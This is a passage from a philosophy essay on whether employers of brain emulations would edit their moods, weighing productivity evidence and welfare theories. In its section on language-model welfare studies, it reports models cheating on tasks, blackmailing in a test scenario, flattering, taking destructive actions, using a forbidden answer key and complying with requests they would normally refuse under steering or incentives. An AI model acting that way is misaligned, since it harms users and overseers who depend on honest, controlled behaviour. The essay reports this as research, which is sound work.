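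Hanson limits his claim to the early emulation era and offers no "long term assurances", while Alexander is more concerned with where the pressure leads. They could both be right. A commenter under *Alexander on Age of Em* gave a reason to think the early era would be short. If a modified emulation does the same work with 10% less computing power, its copies can take over a whole industry. Suppose the wage is 100. The modified copy costs 90 to run and pays its developers a licence fee of 5, which leaves its owner 5 better off. Developers could earn a twentieth of an industry's wages this way, so many people would look for such modifications.

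In a post on Econlib, Caplan suggests that employers could get focused workers without drugs by choosing "robot-like humans" to scan. He adds that if such emulations are conscious, their lives will be hard and perhaps hellish, but he does not explain why. Someone who loves routine might be an employer's first choice and enjoy the work very much.

### Would selection leave most desires frustrated?

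In an earlier blog post, Hanson suggested that emulations ought to be hungry, hurt or badly frustrated at times, because those feelings are useful. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that an emulation need never feel physical hunger or pain. The two claims are most consistent if the useful hunger is for things an emulation can run short of, such as customers or computing time. Even then, his suggestion supports keeping a bad feeling only where nothing more pleasant would do the same job.

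Some of his readers debated whether things would be worse than that. One reasoned that if emulations compete hard enough for long enough, the survivors will want whatever leads to more copies of themselves. Their population will eventually reach the limit physical resources can support, after which each emulation can leave only one successor on average. If each tries for ten, nine attempts in ten fail. On this view, emulations in a stable population would mostly not get what they wanted.

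Another reader replied that pigs also live in a population that has reached its limit, because farmers stop adding pigs when the next one would cost as much to raise as it is worth. Pigs need not be frustrated as a result, and a farmer could in principle keep only happy ones. The first reader agreed that happy pigs would suit pig breeders, but thought the comparison failed because farmers decide which pigs breed, so what a pig wants has little effect on how many descendants it has. Emulations would make choices that affected how many copies they had, so selection would act on their desires.

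Much therefore depends on who orders the copies. In Hanson's argument, the contract lawyer decides whether to have herself copied, and selection among people like her could favour those who always want more copies than they can afford. In Bostrom's economy, the owners decide, so the emulations are like farmed pigs, whose owners choose which to breed. Owners could breed for contentment if it were profitable or cost nothing, though real pig farming suggests they might not.

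Even where emulations choose for themselves, a limit on population does not by itself make anyone miserable. Selection favours behaviour that leads to copies, but an emulation can behave that way because it wants something else. Humans, for example, evolved to want sex, and people who use contraception satisfy that desire without having children. An emulated lawyer who mainly wanted to draft good contracts could do so every day, and employers might copy her often for that reason. A lawyer who was never satisfied might work a little harder and replace her, but showing this would require evidence about productivity. Failure may also hurt less when people expect it. Under Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness, an emulation that expects nine refusals in ten is not disappointed when they come.

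The argument also treats each emulation as competing for itself. Shulman's 2010 paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* instead considers selection among groups of related copies. A worker bee normally leaves no offspring, but her behaviour can still spread because it helps the colony reproduce. Similarly, a copy in a successful clan could be content to do her job and end, without wanting copies of herself. The clan would still tend to keep whichever mood made its members most useful.

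Other readers were more hopeful. One wanted engineers to replace most punishments with rewards, much as Pearce proposes. Another saw no reason to make a toiling emulation that did not love its work, since engineers could tune a software version of Prozac precisely and undo it at once. If loving the work does not reduce output, employers have no commercial reason to leave it out, but they have a commercial reason to add it only if it raises output.

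### Workers who feel nothing

Employers might choose neither joy nor misery. Bostrom points out that pleasure and pain motivate animals but may not be the best way to motivate complex software. An artificial agent could instead have an explicit utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and choose the action with the highest expected score. Such an agent might still be conscious in other ways. Bostrom also considers a more extreme outcome, in which competition produces workers who are not conscious at all.

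*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* is about whether a smart AI that lacked curiosity would give itself some. It surely would if the only alternative to enjoying discovery were having no interest in learning, but an agent can also work out when information is worth having. Suppose a contract has a 10% chance of containing an error that would cost 500, and checking it costs 5. If the check always finds the error in time, it saves 50 on average. A program that can do this sum will check the contract without needing to feel uneasy beforehand or pleased afterwards.

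An emulation would have to change a great deal to work without feelings. Human brains rely on feelings to start and stop most activities, so an engineer who removed them would have to replace everything they did. Rats that lost nearly all their dopamine still liked sugar but never went to get any. An emulated lawyer with half her motivation removed might likewise draft nothing, and employers would keep copying the unedited version. There may be no series of small, profitable edits that leads from a human brain to an efficient mind without feelings.

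Developers might get around this by finding parts of the brain that contribute to feeling but do little for a particular job. If a trimmed copy cost 90 to run instead of 100 and did the same work, after 100 rounds of full reinvestment there would be about 38,000 trimmed copies for every untrimmed one. The pressure to trim would be far stronger than the pressure against a kinder mood that reduced output by 2%. Developers could also build software from scratch, which might have no feelings to remove.

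Alexander takes this much further in *Ascended Economy?*, a follow-up to his review. He imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software. Each change raises profits. If every company did the same and sold only to other companies, the economy could keep growing with nobody left in it to benefit.

He narrows this claim later in the essay. The first companies arose to sell things to people, and people are the investors of last resort, so he thinks an economy that served no humans would arise only by accident or if someone deliberately set it up. He also expects superintelligent AI to change everything before such an economy could develop. His argument therefore makes a workforce without feelings more plausible than an economy that benefits no one, since the owners and customers could still be human.

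If the workers felt nothing, no mood edit could make their lives better or worse. Bostrom thinks replacing conscious workers with unconscious ones could remove almost all value from the future. But someone convinced that conscious workers are most productive when miserable might reasonably prefer unconscious ones.

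## Does a better mood raise or lower output?

There is little experimental evidence that misery makes people more productive, though researchers have studied only a few jobs. Mildly cheerful people tend to get more done, but low spirits may help with some careful work. Experiments on language models provide another kind of evidence, though researchers dispute whether these models have anything like moods.

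### Comedy clips and call centres

In *Happiness and Productivity*, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015) tried to make randomly chosen people happier and then measured how much work they did. Some watched a comedy clip, and others got free chocolate, fruit and drinks. Participants then added two-digit numbers under a time limit and earned money for each correct answer. Those who got the clip or the snacks were about 12% more productive. According to the University of Warwick, where the three economists worked, the four experiments had more than 700 participants.

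The clip is better evidence than the snacks, because people who have just had free chocolate may work harder to return the favour. The comparison group also watched a film, one much like a screen saver, so the difference isn't just the effect of sitting in front of a screen. In another of the experiments, people who had suffered a bereavement or a serious illness in the family were less happy and less productive, but grief also disturbs sleep and concentration, so this is weaker evidence about mood.

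In their slides, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi say that happiness does not raise people's ability but makes them put in more effort. The 2009 version of *Happiness and Productivity* likewise reports that people did more work of the same quality. This makes the result a weaker guide to emulations. Someone who adds numbers lazily in a laboratory loses only a little money, which leaves plenty of room for a good mood to increase effort. An emulation on a subsistence wage may stop running if she slows down, so she is probably trying hard already.

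Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2024), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, studied about 1,800 sales workers at the call centres of BT, a British telecommunications company. Each week for six months, the workers rated their happiness by clicking on one of five faces in an email. Good sales can cause happiness as well as result from it, so the economists looked for changes in mood that were unrelated to sales. They used the weather, because gloomy skies lowered the mood of workers who could see them through the windows.

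Workers sold more when the view made them happier, mainly because they turned more of their calls into sales. They also made slightly more calls per hour, but did not take fewer breaks or days off. The University of Oxford summarised the gain as 13%. This is close to the laboratory figure, but probably by coincidence, because the two studies changed mood by different amounts.

In telephone sales, a cheerful voice may persuade customers regardless of how the seller feels. Adding numbers involves no customer, so the laboratory result is better evidence that a good mood helps with the work itself. Neither study covers surgery, research, contract drafting, or any job whose results take months to judge.

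### Careful work and very high moods

A wrong sum in the laboratory cost the participant one small payment. In other jobs mistakes have serious consequences, and the social psychologist Joseph Forgas has argued that mild sadness makes people more attentive to detail. In *On Being Happy and Gullible* (2008), Forgas and East showed people happy or sad films, then videos of interviews with theft suspects, some of whom were lying. Sad viewers were better at spotting the liars.

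Forgas, Goldenberg and Unkelbach put small ornaments on the counter of a Sydney shop and later asked customers what they had seen (*Can Bad Weather Improve Your Memory?*, 2009). Customers remembered about three times as many ornaments on cold, rainy days as on sunny days. Bad weather reduced BT's sales, but it may have improved these shoppers' memories.

In a well-known 1979 experiment, students judged how much control they had over a light, and depressed students were more accurate than others. Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment with two new groups in *Sadder ≠ Wiser?* (2022) and found no such advantage. They tested lasting depression, so their result does not refute Forgas, whose participants were sad for a few minutes. But it is a reason to be wary of striking results from small studies of mood and judgement.

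Other research makes it plausible that some low moods help people check their work. In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Williams (2026) summarises studies in which fearful or depressed people pay more attention to new or negative things around them. People in a good mood more often read an ambiguous situation favourably. So a cheerful lawyer might decide that an odd clause is probably fine, when a worried one would look it up.

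The same research suggests that real suffering is unlikely to produce careful work. Intense pain makes people worse at telling high tones from low ones, and at noticing whether a letter matches the one shown two letters earlier. People in continuing pain also take more risks and give too much weight to immediate relief. The effect also varies between unpleasant moods. In one experiment, fearful people made pessimistic judgements and angry people made optimistic ones. An employer who wanted cautious workers would have to choose the right unpleasant feeling and keep it mild.

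A small calculation shows how the cost of errors could change the best mood. Suppose that in her usual mood a lawyer drafts 100 contracts, each worth 10 to her employer, and that 1% of them contain an error that costs 200. The employer gains

100 × (10 − 0.01 × 200) = 800

If a good mood raises her output by 12%, the employer is still better off as long as her error rate stays below about 1.43%. If each error costs 500 instead, the employer gains 500 from her work in her usual mood, and the good mood is better for the employer only if her error rate stays below about 1.11%. Most employers would know roughly what an error costs, but nobody has measured how a mood that raises output by 12% affects a lawyer's error rate.

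Most of the evidence on very high moods is about who succeeds in life. *The Optimum Level of Well-Being* (Oishi, Diener and Lucas, 2007) found that the happiest people did best in close relationships and voluntary work, while people slightly less happy had higher incomes and more education. These are correlations, and very contented people may care less about money. Mania is clearer evidence that an extreme mood can ruin judgement, since it makes people reckless, but it involves much more than feeling good.

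All the experiments on normal mood made small changes that lasted minutes or weeks, so their results can't be extrapolated linearly to large edits. For example, if a comedy clip raises mood by half a point on a scale from −10 to 10 and output by 12%, a linear extrapolation predicts that raising mood by 5 points would more than double output. People who are that much happier than average do not do twice as much work. A large edit would also push a brain into states it never normally enters, where the same relationship may not hold.

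### How researchers score the wellbeing of language models

Researchers can push language models much further from their normal state than they could ethically push a person. In the most extensive study, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues measured the functional wellbeing of 56 models without taking a view on whether the models feel anything.

Williams describes the main method. Ren and colleagues gave a model two transcripts of conversations, laid out as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". They repeated this with many pairs and fitted a score to each conversation. The score has an average *μ* and a spread *σ*, since a model does not always give the same answer. In models of this type, the probability of preferring conversation 1 to conversation 2 is

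*P* = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the first conversation scores 1 point higher on average and both spreads are 0.7, the model should prefer it about 84% of the time.

Choices between single conversations can't show which ones are good and which are bad, because adding the same constant to every score changes no choice. Comparisons of bundles can in principle fix the zero point, as long as the values of two conversations simply add up. Suppose every fitted score is too high by an unknown amount *k*. Conversations truly worth *a* and *b* then have fitted scores of *a* + *k* and *b* + *k*, while the two together have *a* + *b* + *k*. So

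*k* = (*a* + *k*) + (*b* + *k*) − (*a* + *b* + *k*)

If two conversations score 3 and 4 and the pair scores 5, then *k* is 2, and a conversation with a fitted score of 2 is neutral. Ren and colleagues had models compare bundles, and they report a zero point that separates good experiences from bad. But this kind of zero point separates what a model would rather have from what it would rather avoid, and pleasant feeling might begin somewhere else, even in a mind that has feelings.

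Coding and debugging scored +0.70, legal and compliance tasks +0.13, and tedious tasks −0.33. Attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules scored lowest, at −1.63. The scores correlated moderately with the models' own ratings, from 1 to 7, of their happiness after a conversation, with an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models. Models with a tool for ending conversations also used it more in low-scoring ones, though this link was much stronger for some models than for others.

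Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that the smaller model in each family was happier than the larger one. Ren interprets this as a sign that larger models notice rudeness and tedium more, which would make their low scores a side effect of ability rather than a cause of it. To find out whether mood affects performance, researchers have to change the mood of a single model.

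### Inputs that make a model "euphoric"

Ren and colleagues did this by designing inputs that a model would prefer to almost anything else, which they call euphorics. To make a euphoric image, they started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the model's preference for it. The images look like coloured static to people, but the models describe them as kittens, smiling faces and gardens. They also used reinforcement learning to write euphoric text about things like warm sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand.

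*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a blog guide to the study, reports that one model's image overtook the best natural image after about 75 of the 500 steps. The researchers had optimised the images only for preference, but after seeing them, models also rated their own happiness at 6.5 out of 7 instead of 5.3 and wrote in a more positive tone. Their performance on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions stayed about the same.

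If an emulation's mood worked in the same way, its owner could choose a pleasant setting without losing output. But these tests are mostly short tasks, which give a model little chance to slack off or look for another image. In a separate experiment, the models could seek out euphoric images by choosing repeatedly between four options, without knowing in advance which one led to them. Over 100 rounds, three models chose that option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random. The study doesn't show what they would have done if they'd had work to do instead.

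The promise of euphoric images also made models somewhat more willing to carry out requests they would normally refuse. The effect was usually below 10 percentage points and mostly below 5. Such promises might be a useful incentive for employers to offer, but customers might also use them to bribe workers.

These preferences are so strong that the researchers may not have changed the models' moods at all. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer. An image made for one model has little or no effect on another, so perhaps each image exploits a quirk in how one model compares options. The rise in self-reported happiness is evidence against this, but a model that sees kittens and smiling babies might write more cheerfully whatever its own state.

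### Steering emotions directly

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, changed a model's internal activity instead of its inputs. According to Williams, they recorded the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read stories about characters feeling different emotions, 171 in all. For each emotion, they subtracted the average activity for the other emotions from the average for that one. They could then steer the model by pushing its activity along the resulting direction, or vector.

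The main dimension along which the emotion vectors differed had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. But pleasantness did not predict how well the model behaved. Steering it towards desperation made it more likely to cheat on its tasks and to blackmail someone in a test scenario, whereas steering it towards either happiness or sadness made blackmail less likely. Steering it towards love made it flatter more. If emulations gave similar results, an employer would want to avoid desperation but would have no reason to prefer a happy worker to a sad one.

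Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the model before and after the training that turned it from a text predictor into an assistant. On average, the vectors for "brooding" and "reflective" became more active, and those for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" became less active. If the developers were aiming only for a useful assistant, this is a small example of training for usefulness producing an apparent mood that isn't joyful. It is weak evidence about emulations, though, because the developers might have wanted a serious tone for its own sake.

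*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, describes a welfare axis along which models can be steered. Steering towards punishment makes them doubt themselves and backtrack too much, while steering towards reward makes them more confident. An employer would not want a worker who restarts every calculation or who is sure of her wrong answers. The best setting is presumably the one at which confidence matches accuracy, which may or may not be pleasant.

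A model can also keep answering questions well in a state that seems very bad. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a direction for pain from 25 models and used it to steer some of them. One model answered 69% of factual questions correctly while steered, compared with 68.5% normally, but it became far more willing to take destructive actions, even when these gained it nothing. If misery had the same effect on emulated workers, it might lead to sabotage or carelessness without making their routine answers worse.

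### Less frustration, with and without more mistakes

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, studied a milder and more natural kind of distress. They rejected the answers of an AI model, Gemma 3 27B, several times in a row, whether or not the answers were good. Another AI model scored the frustration in its replies from 0 to 10. After four rejected answers to ordinary requests, the average score was 4.58, compared with 0.33 in similar conversations without rejection.

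After seven rejections the model broke rules more often, mainly by looking up a forbidden answer key, but it was no worse at correcting arithmetic errors. Like the people who watched comedy clips, it seems to have changed in approach more than in ability. However, Jhaveri and colleagues cite another experiment by Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders in which repeated rejection made the same family of models perform worse.

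Jhaveri and colleagues then trained several versions of the model to be less frustrated. They trained one on its own correct solutions to maths problems, rewritten in a calm tone, and on finding and fixing planted errors. Other versions were trained on neutrally worded solutions with the same error-fixing practice, or on calm solutions without it. They trained another version to have a joyful character, and the last on documents that presented failure in a different light. The table shows how each version differed from the original model in frustration after seven rejections and in the number of wrong steps it repaired in a separate arithmetic test.

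| Training | Frustration, in points out of 10 | Wrong steps repaired, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions with error practice | −1.5 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions with error practice | −0.7 | About the same |
| Calm solutions without error practice | −0.8 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful character | −2.0 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | −1.2 | −22.7 |

All five versions were less frustrated and broke fewer rules, but only those that had practised on errors could still correct them as well as before. In another test, the joyful model caught 24.5% of planted errors and the original caught 40.5%, so the joyful model missed about 27% more. If the lawyer's error rate rose by the same proportion, from 1% to 1.27%, a 12% gain in output would still pay when an error costs 200, but not when it costs 500.

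The documents about failure did the most damage, even though they change what a worker believes about setbacks rather than editing her feelings. This version repaired far fewer wrong steps and flagged 21% of correct solutions for fixing, compared with 10% for the original. The joyful and failure-document versions each come from a single training run on one model, so their exact ranking means little.

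The results suggest that a mood edit's effect on accuracy is not fixed. An employer who made an emulation calmer could also have her practise finding errors, and she might become both more contented and more careful. Jhaveri and colleagues recommend keeping functional welfare within a safe range instead of making models as happy as possible, because very low states may lead to cheating and very high ones to flattery and compliance.

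### Do these experiments measure mood at all?

In October 2026, Williams examined the work of Ren, Sofroniew and Han and concluded that it does not establish even a functional version of pleasure and displeasure. He grants that each team found internal states that vary in strength and respond sensibly to events. For example, when a user reports taking a painkiller, Claude's emotion vectors shift as the dose rises from safe to dangerous. But a state with these properties could instead be a preference, a belief about someone's feelings, or part of an act.

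A chess player can know that she is winning without feeling much pleasure, and people sometimes feel more anxious as they get closer to a goal. Han's axis might likewise track success without tracking pleasure. A creature that feels pleasure or pain should also try to prolong the pleasure or relieve the pain. Williams thinks the tool for ending conversations comes closest to testing this, but a model might end a conversation because it judges the topic inappropriate, without finding it unpleasant.

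Williams also says that Ren and colleagues did not test whether models seek more of what they like. This seems too strong, since three models kept going back to the euphoric images. But repeated choice may show wanting without liking in models, as it does in rats that keep going back to an electrified rod when given the right stimulation.

Another difficulty is that a person's pain belongs to that person, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude uses the same emotion vectors for itself, the user and characters in stories. A fear vector like that looks more like knowledge about fear than like fear. Tagliabue and colleagues found a pain direction that responded to harm aimed at the model and not to suffering that the user described. That offers an answer for pain, although an actor can also track an injured character's pain from that character's point of view without being hurt.

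The evidence that Claude represents emotions may be less impressive than it looks. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore context, and could still identify the emotion in stories that never named it. Words associated with sadness, for example, are enough to identify it. Such word associations don't explain why steering changes behaviour, so the steering experiments are the stronger evidence that the emotion vectors affect behaviour.

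*Position: AI Welfare Is Bullshit* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) goes further. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, it argues that developers choose both how to train a model and which signs of welfare to measure, so ordinary training decisions can create or remove the evidence, and no independent evidence would show that the measurements were wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare only needs to predict behaviour, and that their measures partly predicted when Gemma would break rules.

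That is a reasonable defence for someone who wants to prevent cheating. It doesn't help with the question that matters for emulations, because a state can predict output perfectly without being pleasant or unpleasant for anyone. An emulation of a particular person would be easier to interpret than a language model, which has no original. Researchers could compare the emulation's edited brain activity with the original person's activity in a known mood.

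### Is the most productive mood a pleasant one?

The human experiments give stronger evidence that some work goes best in a pleasant mood than their small effects suggest. Suppose output rises with mood to a single peak and then falls. If cheering people up makes them more productive, they must have started below the peak. Most people report that their ordinary mood is mildly pleasant, so the best mood for tasks like adding numbers would be at least a little more pleasant than that, though nobody has found where the peak is.

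This argument depends on people's ordinary mood being above the zero point, which surveys can't establish. It also assumes output peaks at only one mood. Software could create moods no person has had, such as dread that sharpens attention without disturbing concentration, and an employer would look for whichever mood produced the most output. The argument is weaker for careful work because mild worry may help, though only a few studies suggest this.

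Experiments on language models add little evidence on this point. The results with euphoric images suggest that something like a good mood doesn't necessarily lower performance on short tasks, but no experiment found that it raised performance. The calm version of Gemma that also had error practice became better at repairing mistakes, though the practice seems to have mattered more than the calm.

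Even where cheerful people do more work, an employer might not need the cheerfulness. Oswald and colleagues attribute their 12% gain in output to effort, and effort depends on wanting, which an engineer could raise without raising liking. To test the two separately, a researcher could start four copies of the lawyer from the same saved state, raise liking in one, wanting in another and both in a third, and leave the fourth alone. If the copy with only wanting raised did as much good work as the copy with both raised, employers would have no commercial reason to raise liking too.

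## Would a life made pleasant by editing be a good life?

Suppose an employer raises liking anyway, out of kindness or because it costs nothing. An emulated lawyer drafts contracts for 15 of her 16 waking hours every day. She owns nothing, because all her wages go on hardware. Her mood used to average −1 on a scale from −10 to 10. Her employer raised her hedonic set point by 5, so her mood now averages 4, and she feels deeply content from the moment she wakes. Nothing else about her life has changed.

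Whether her life is now good for her depends on what makes a life good for the person living it. Hedonists think it is how pleasant the life feels, while desire theorists think it is how far the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

### If pleasure is what counts

Sumner (1996) distinguishes hedonism about welfare from two other views with the same name. One is that people ultimately act only to gain pleasure and avoid pain, and the other is that pleasure is the only good thing. A hedonist about welfare need not accept either. Such a hedonist could agree that the lawyer wants things besides pleasure and that her employer treats her unjustly, and still think that the lawyer's life is going well for her.

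If the value of each waking hour equals its mood score, the edit raised the lawyer's daily total from −16 to +64. Before calling her life good, a hedonist would need to know that she is conscious, that a mood of 4 is above the zero point, and that the edit changed what she feels and not only what she says she feels. If all three are true, the hedonist would conclude that she is better off than a rich emulation who sails all day in a mood that averages 3. Many people will find that hard to believe, but a hedonist can reply that they are imagining how they would feel in her place, which is much worse than 4.

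### If getting what she wants is what counts

Raising the lawyer's set point need not change what she wants, so a desire theorist might think it did almost nothing for her. Suppose she has ten equally strong desires. She wants to draft good contracts, to have her colleagues' respect and to go on existing, and she gets all three. She also wants a home of her own, an afternoon off and five other things, none of which she will ever have. After the edit, she still satisfies only three of her ten desires. On this view, her contentment counts only if she wants to be content.

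The edit might give her new desires, depending on what a desire is. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini describe a hedonic theory on which someone desires a thing if she is disposed to feel pleasure when she seems to have it. On this theory, an edit that made her enjoy contracts more would also make her want them more. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are not persuaded, because someone could want to do her duty without taking pleasure in it. The rats that liked sugar but never went to get it are further evidence against the theory.

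On a desire theory, an engineer could do more for the lawyer by editing her desires directly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button at least once. If the engineer added ninety preferences like these, the lawyer would have 93 satisfied desires out of 100.

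That count is misleading if the new desires are weak. Suppose she would rather have a 1% chance of an afternoon off than a guarantee that someone presses the button. If the afternoon is worth *F* to her and the button *B*, then

0.01 × *F* > *B*

so the afternoon matters more than 100 times as much as the button. Ninety desires as weak as this one would together be worth less than 0.9 of an afternoon off.

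But the engineer could make her care intensely about the stars, which already exist, so she would never have to give anything up for them. It is then hard to compare the worth of her satisfaction with that of anyone else's. As with rewards, multiplying the strength of all her preferences by a million would leave her choices the same. We can therefore tell from her choices that she cares more about stars than about afternoons off, but not whether she cares more about stars than her employer cares about yachts. Some philosophers would give every agent's preferences equal weight, but Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a complex mind.

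Many desire theorists would give no weight to a wish for fourteen stars. Some exclude malicious preferences, and some exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on the lawns of Princeton. Others require the person to endorse the preference, perhaps by wanting to have it, or to feel joy or stress depending on whether it is satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could probably meet such conditions. Human desires for love, knowledge and achievement are reasonable, and virtual reality could satisfy close analogues of them with few resources.

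The lawyer's case supports them. If an engineer strengthened her desire to draft good contracts until she cared about little else, the desire would be reasonable, and she would endorse it and satisfy it every day. It would resemble an adaptive preference, meaning one shaped by poor options, but none of these conditions would rule it out.

I think a better objection is that creating a desire in order to satisfy it may not benefit anyone. A host who secretly salts a guest's food and then brings him water has satisfied a desire, but the guest is no better off than if he had never been thirsty. If what matters is having few frustrated desires, giving the lawyer ninety new satisfied desires doesn't help her, because she still has seven frustrated ones. Weakening those seven or giving her an afternoon off would help her.

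### If some things are good whether or not she wants them

Objective lists often include knowledge, achievement, friendship, moral virtue and the appreciation of beauty. Many also include pleasure. On those lists, the edit improved the lawyer's life, but how good that life is overall also depends on how much it has of the other goods.

She may do best on achievement. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital "super-achievers" whose motivation and attention never flag, and someone who contentedly drafts for 15 hours a day comes close to that. They also cite an account by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, on which the best achievements meet difficult goals through plans that divide into ever more detailed sub-plans. A merger agreement with 200 interlocking clauses might qualify, but a single clause drafted by a copy that exists for an hour probably would not.

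They suggest that friendship might consist of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared past. If the lawyer keeps her memories, she can build all three with her colleagues. If she restarts from the same backup every morning, her colleagues may remember a thousand lunches with her, but she will remember none. An objective-list theorist would therefore care how long her memories last, while a hedonist hardly would.

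Other philosophers think a good life consists in exercising the capacities that belong to one's nature. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind might get its nature from its creator's intentions, or from the process that shaped it. If the creator's intentions determine its nature, a mind built to draft contracts flourishes by drafting contracts, however narrow its life is. An employer could then make any job fulfilling by intending it to be. This worry is weaker for an emulation, whose brain comes from a human being. Human nature presumably includes play, family and rest, and one free hour a day leaves little room for them.

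### The experience machine

The best-known argument that pleasant feelings are not enough is Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could stimulate someone's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. She would choose her experiences from a large library, coming out briefly every two years to choose more, and inside she would think they were real. Nozick expected people to refuse for three reasons: they want to do things and not just feel as if they are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

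If most people would refuse, perhaps the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* mentions a list of 28 scholars who have written that the thought experiment refutes hedonism and similar theories. But people may refuse for other reasons. In one test, about a third of those who refused did not accept part of the scenario. Some, for example, worried that the machine would break down.

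They may also prefer to keep the life they have, which psychologists call status quo bias. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along, and asked if they wanted to leave. He told some that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

This made the machine the status quo, so in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) asked students to choose between the machine and reality for a stranger who had spent half his life in each and had enjoyed the machine half much more. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that both options offered equal happiness. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) tested whether people refuse the machine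 because they would lose their family and friends.

| Choice | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine, or stay in reality | 84% |
| Stay in the machine, or leave for prison | 13% |
| Stay in the machine, or leave for Monaco | 50% |
| For a stranger: a happier life in the machine, or real life | 45% |
| For a stranger: equally happy lives in the machine and in reality | 90% |
| Enter a personal machine, or stay in reality | 58% |
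| The same, after family and friends have entered their own machines | 32% |

De Brigard's groups had only 24 students each, and he didn't ask them Nozick's original question, so the difference between 84% and 13% comes from comparing different people. Still, half of his Monaco group would have stayed in a machine even when offered a very pleasant real life. That would be surprising if people valued reality as highly as Nozick thought. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds that people may also refuse the machine because they dislike risk.

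Rowland argues that people can value contact with reality and still value pleasure more, which fits the table well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland's participants had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good. But they did have to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said the choice made no difference. I am more worried that the result doesn't show how much weight people give reality. When two lives are equally happy, even a slight preference for reality settles the choice, so the 90% shows only that most people give reality some weight.

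Nozick later argued against hedonism without using the experience machine. Suppose one person's mood rises from 1 on Monday to 7 on Sunday, while another's falls from 7 to 1. Both weeks total 28, but Nozick thinks most people would prefer a life that gets better, even if it contained slightly less happiness overall. Raising the lawyer's set point lifts every day by the same amount, so a life that was getting worse still gets worse. If she restarts from the same backup each morning, she can't remember her life improving over more than a day.

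### The lawyer is not in a tank

The contented lawyer really does draft contracts that clients rely on, so Nozick's first reason for refusing the machine doesn't apply to her. His second reason was that a person in the tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. That doesn't seem to apply either, since the lawyer can be patient with a difficult client. Her virtual office is a man-made reality, but she knows that, and her dealings with other people are real.

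Nozick also mentions a "transformation machine" that would turn people into the sort of person they wanted to be, which is closer to a mood edit. He thought nobody would use it and then enter the experience machine, and he found such machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. A raised set point does much less, since the lawyer still has to negotiate, make decisions and correct her own mistakes.

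In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested a closer comparison to mood editing by replacing Nozick's machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. Participants chose between pleasure and feelings that suit their situation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% with the machine to 53% with the pill. That doesn't prove the majority right, but it makes it harder to use the usual reaction to Nozick's machine against mood editing.

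Philosophy Now's *The Experience Machine and Psychiatric Drugs* suggests some medicines are arguably "a kind of pharmacological experience machine". The comparison is fair only if the drug also distorts what people believe. If the lawyer's good mood led her to think her employer was fond of her, when he barely knew her name, she would have lost some contact with reality. Engineers could test for this by asking edited and unedited copies the same factual questions about their lives.

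She might pass that test and still have the wrong feelings about the facts. In 1989 Nozick wrote that people want their important emotions "to be based upon facts that hold and to be fitting". Suppose the employer deletes a colleague she likes. The news lowers her mood from 4 to −1, whereas before the edit it would have lowered it from −1 to −6. Her mood is still fitting if it only has to respond to events in the right direction and by about the right amount, but not if nobody should feel content while owning nothing and working 15 hours a day.

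The stricter standard also counts against unedited people. Someone with a naturally high happiness set point may stay cheerful through poverty or a long illness, and few people would say that her cheerfulness makes her life worse. A general good mood isn't about anything in particular, so it is harder to call mistaken than pride in a contract that someone else wrote, though one could argue that cheerful people often overestimate how much they have to be cheerful about.

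### Is the contentment really hers?

The bioethicist Carl Elliott also writes about fit in *Sisyphus Gets a Prescription* (Elliott, 2021). Sisyphus, condemned by the gods to push a boulder uphill for ever, is burned out, and a doctor on Zoom prescribes Zoloft and Ativan. He has no evidence-based reason to refuse, because in the story trials have shown that the drugs improve quality of life "among mortals condemned to perform futile work for eternity". The joke works because his misery seems to suit his situation, and the pills would change only the misery. The lawyer's work isn't futile, so her contentment is less absurd than his would be, but her long hours and poverty are still reasons to be unhappy.

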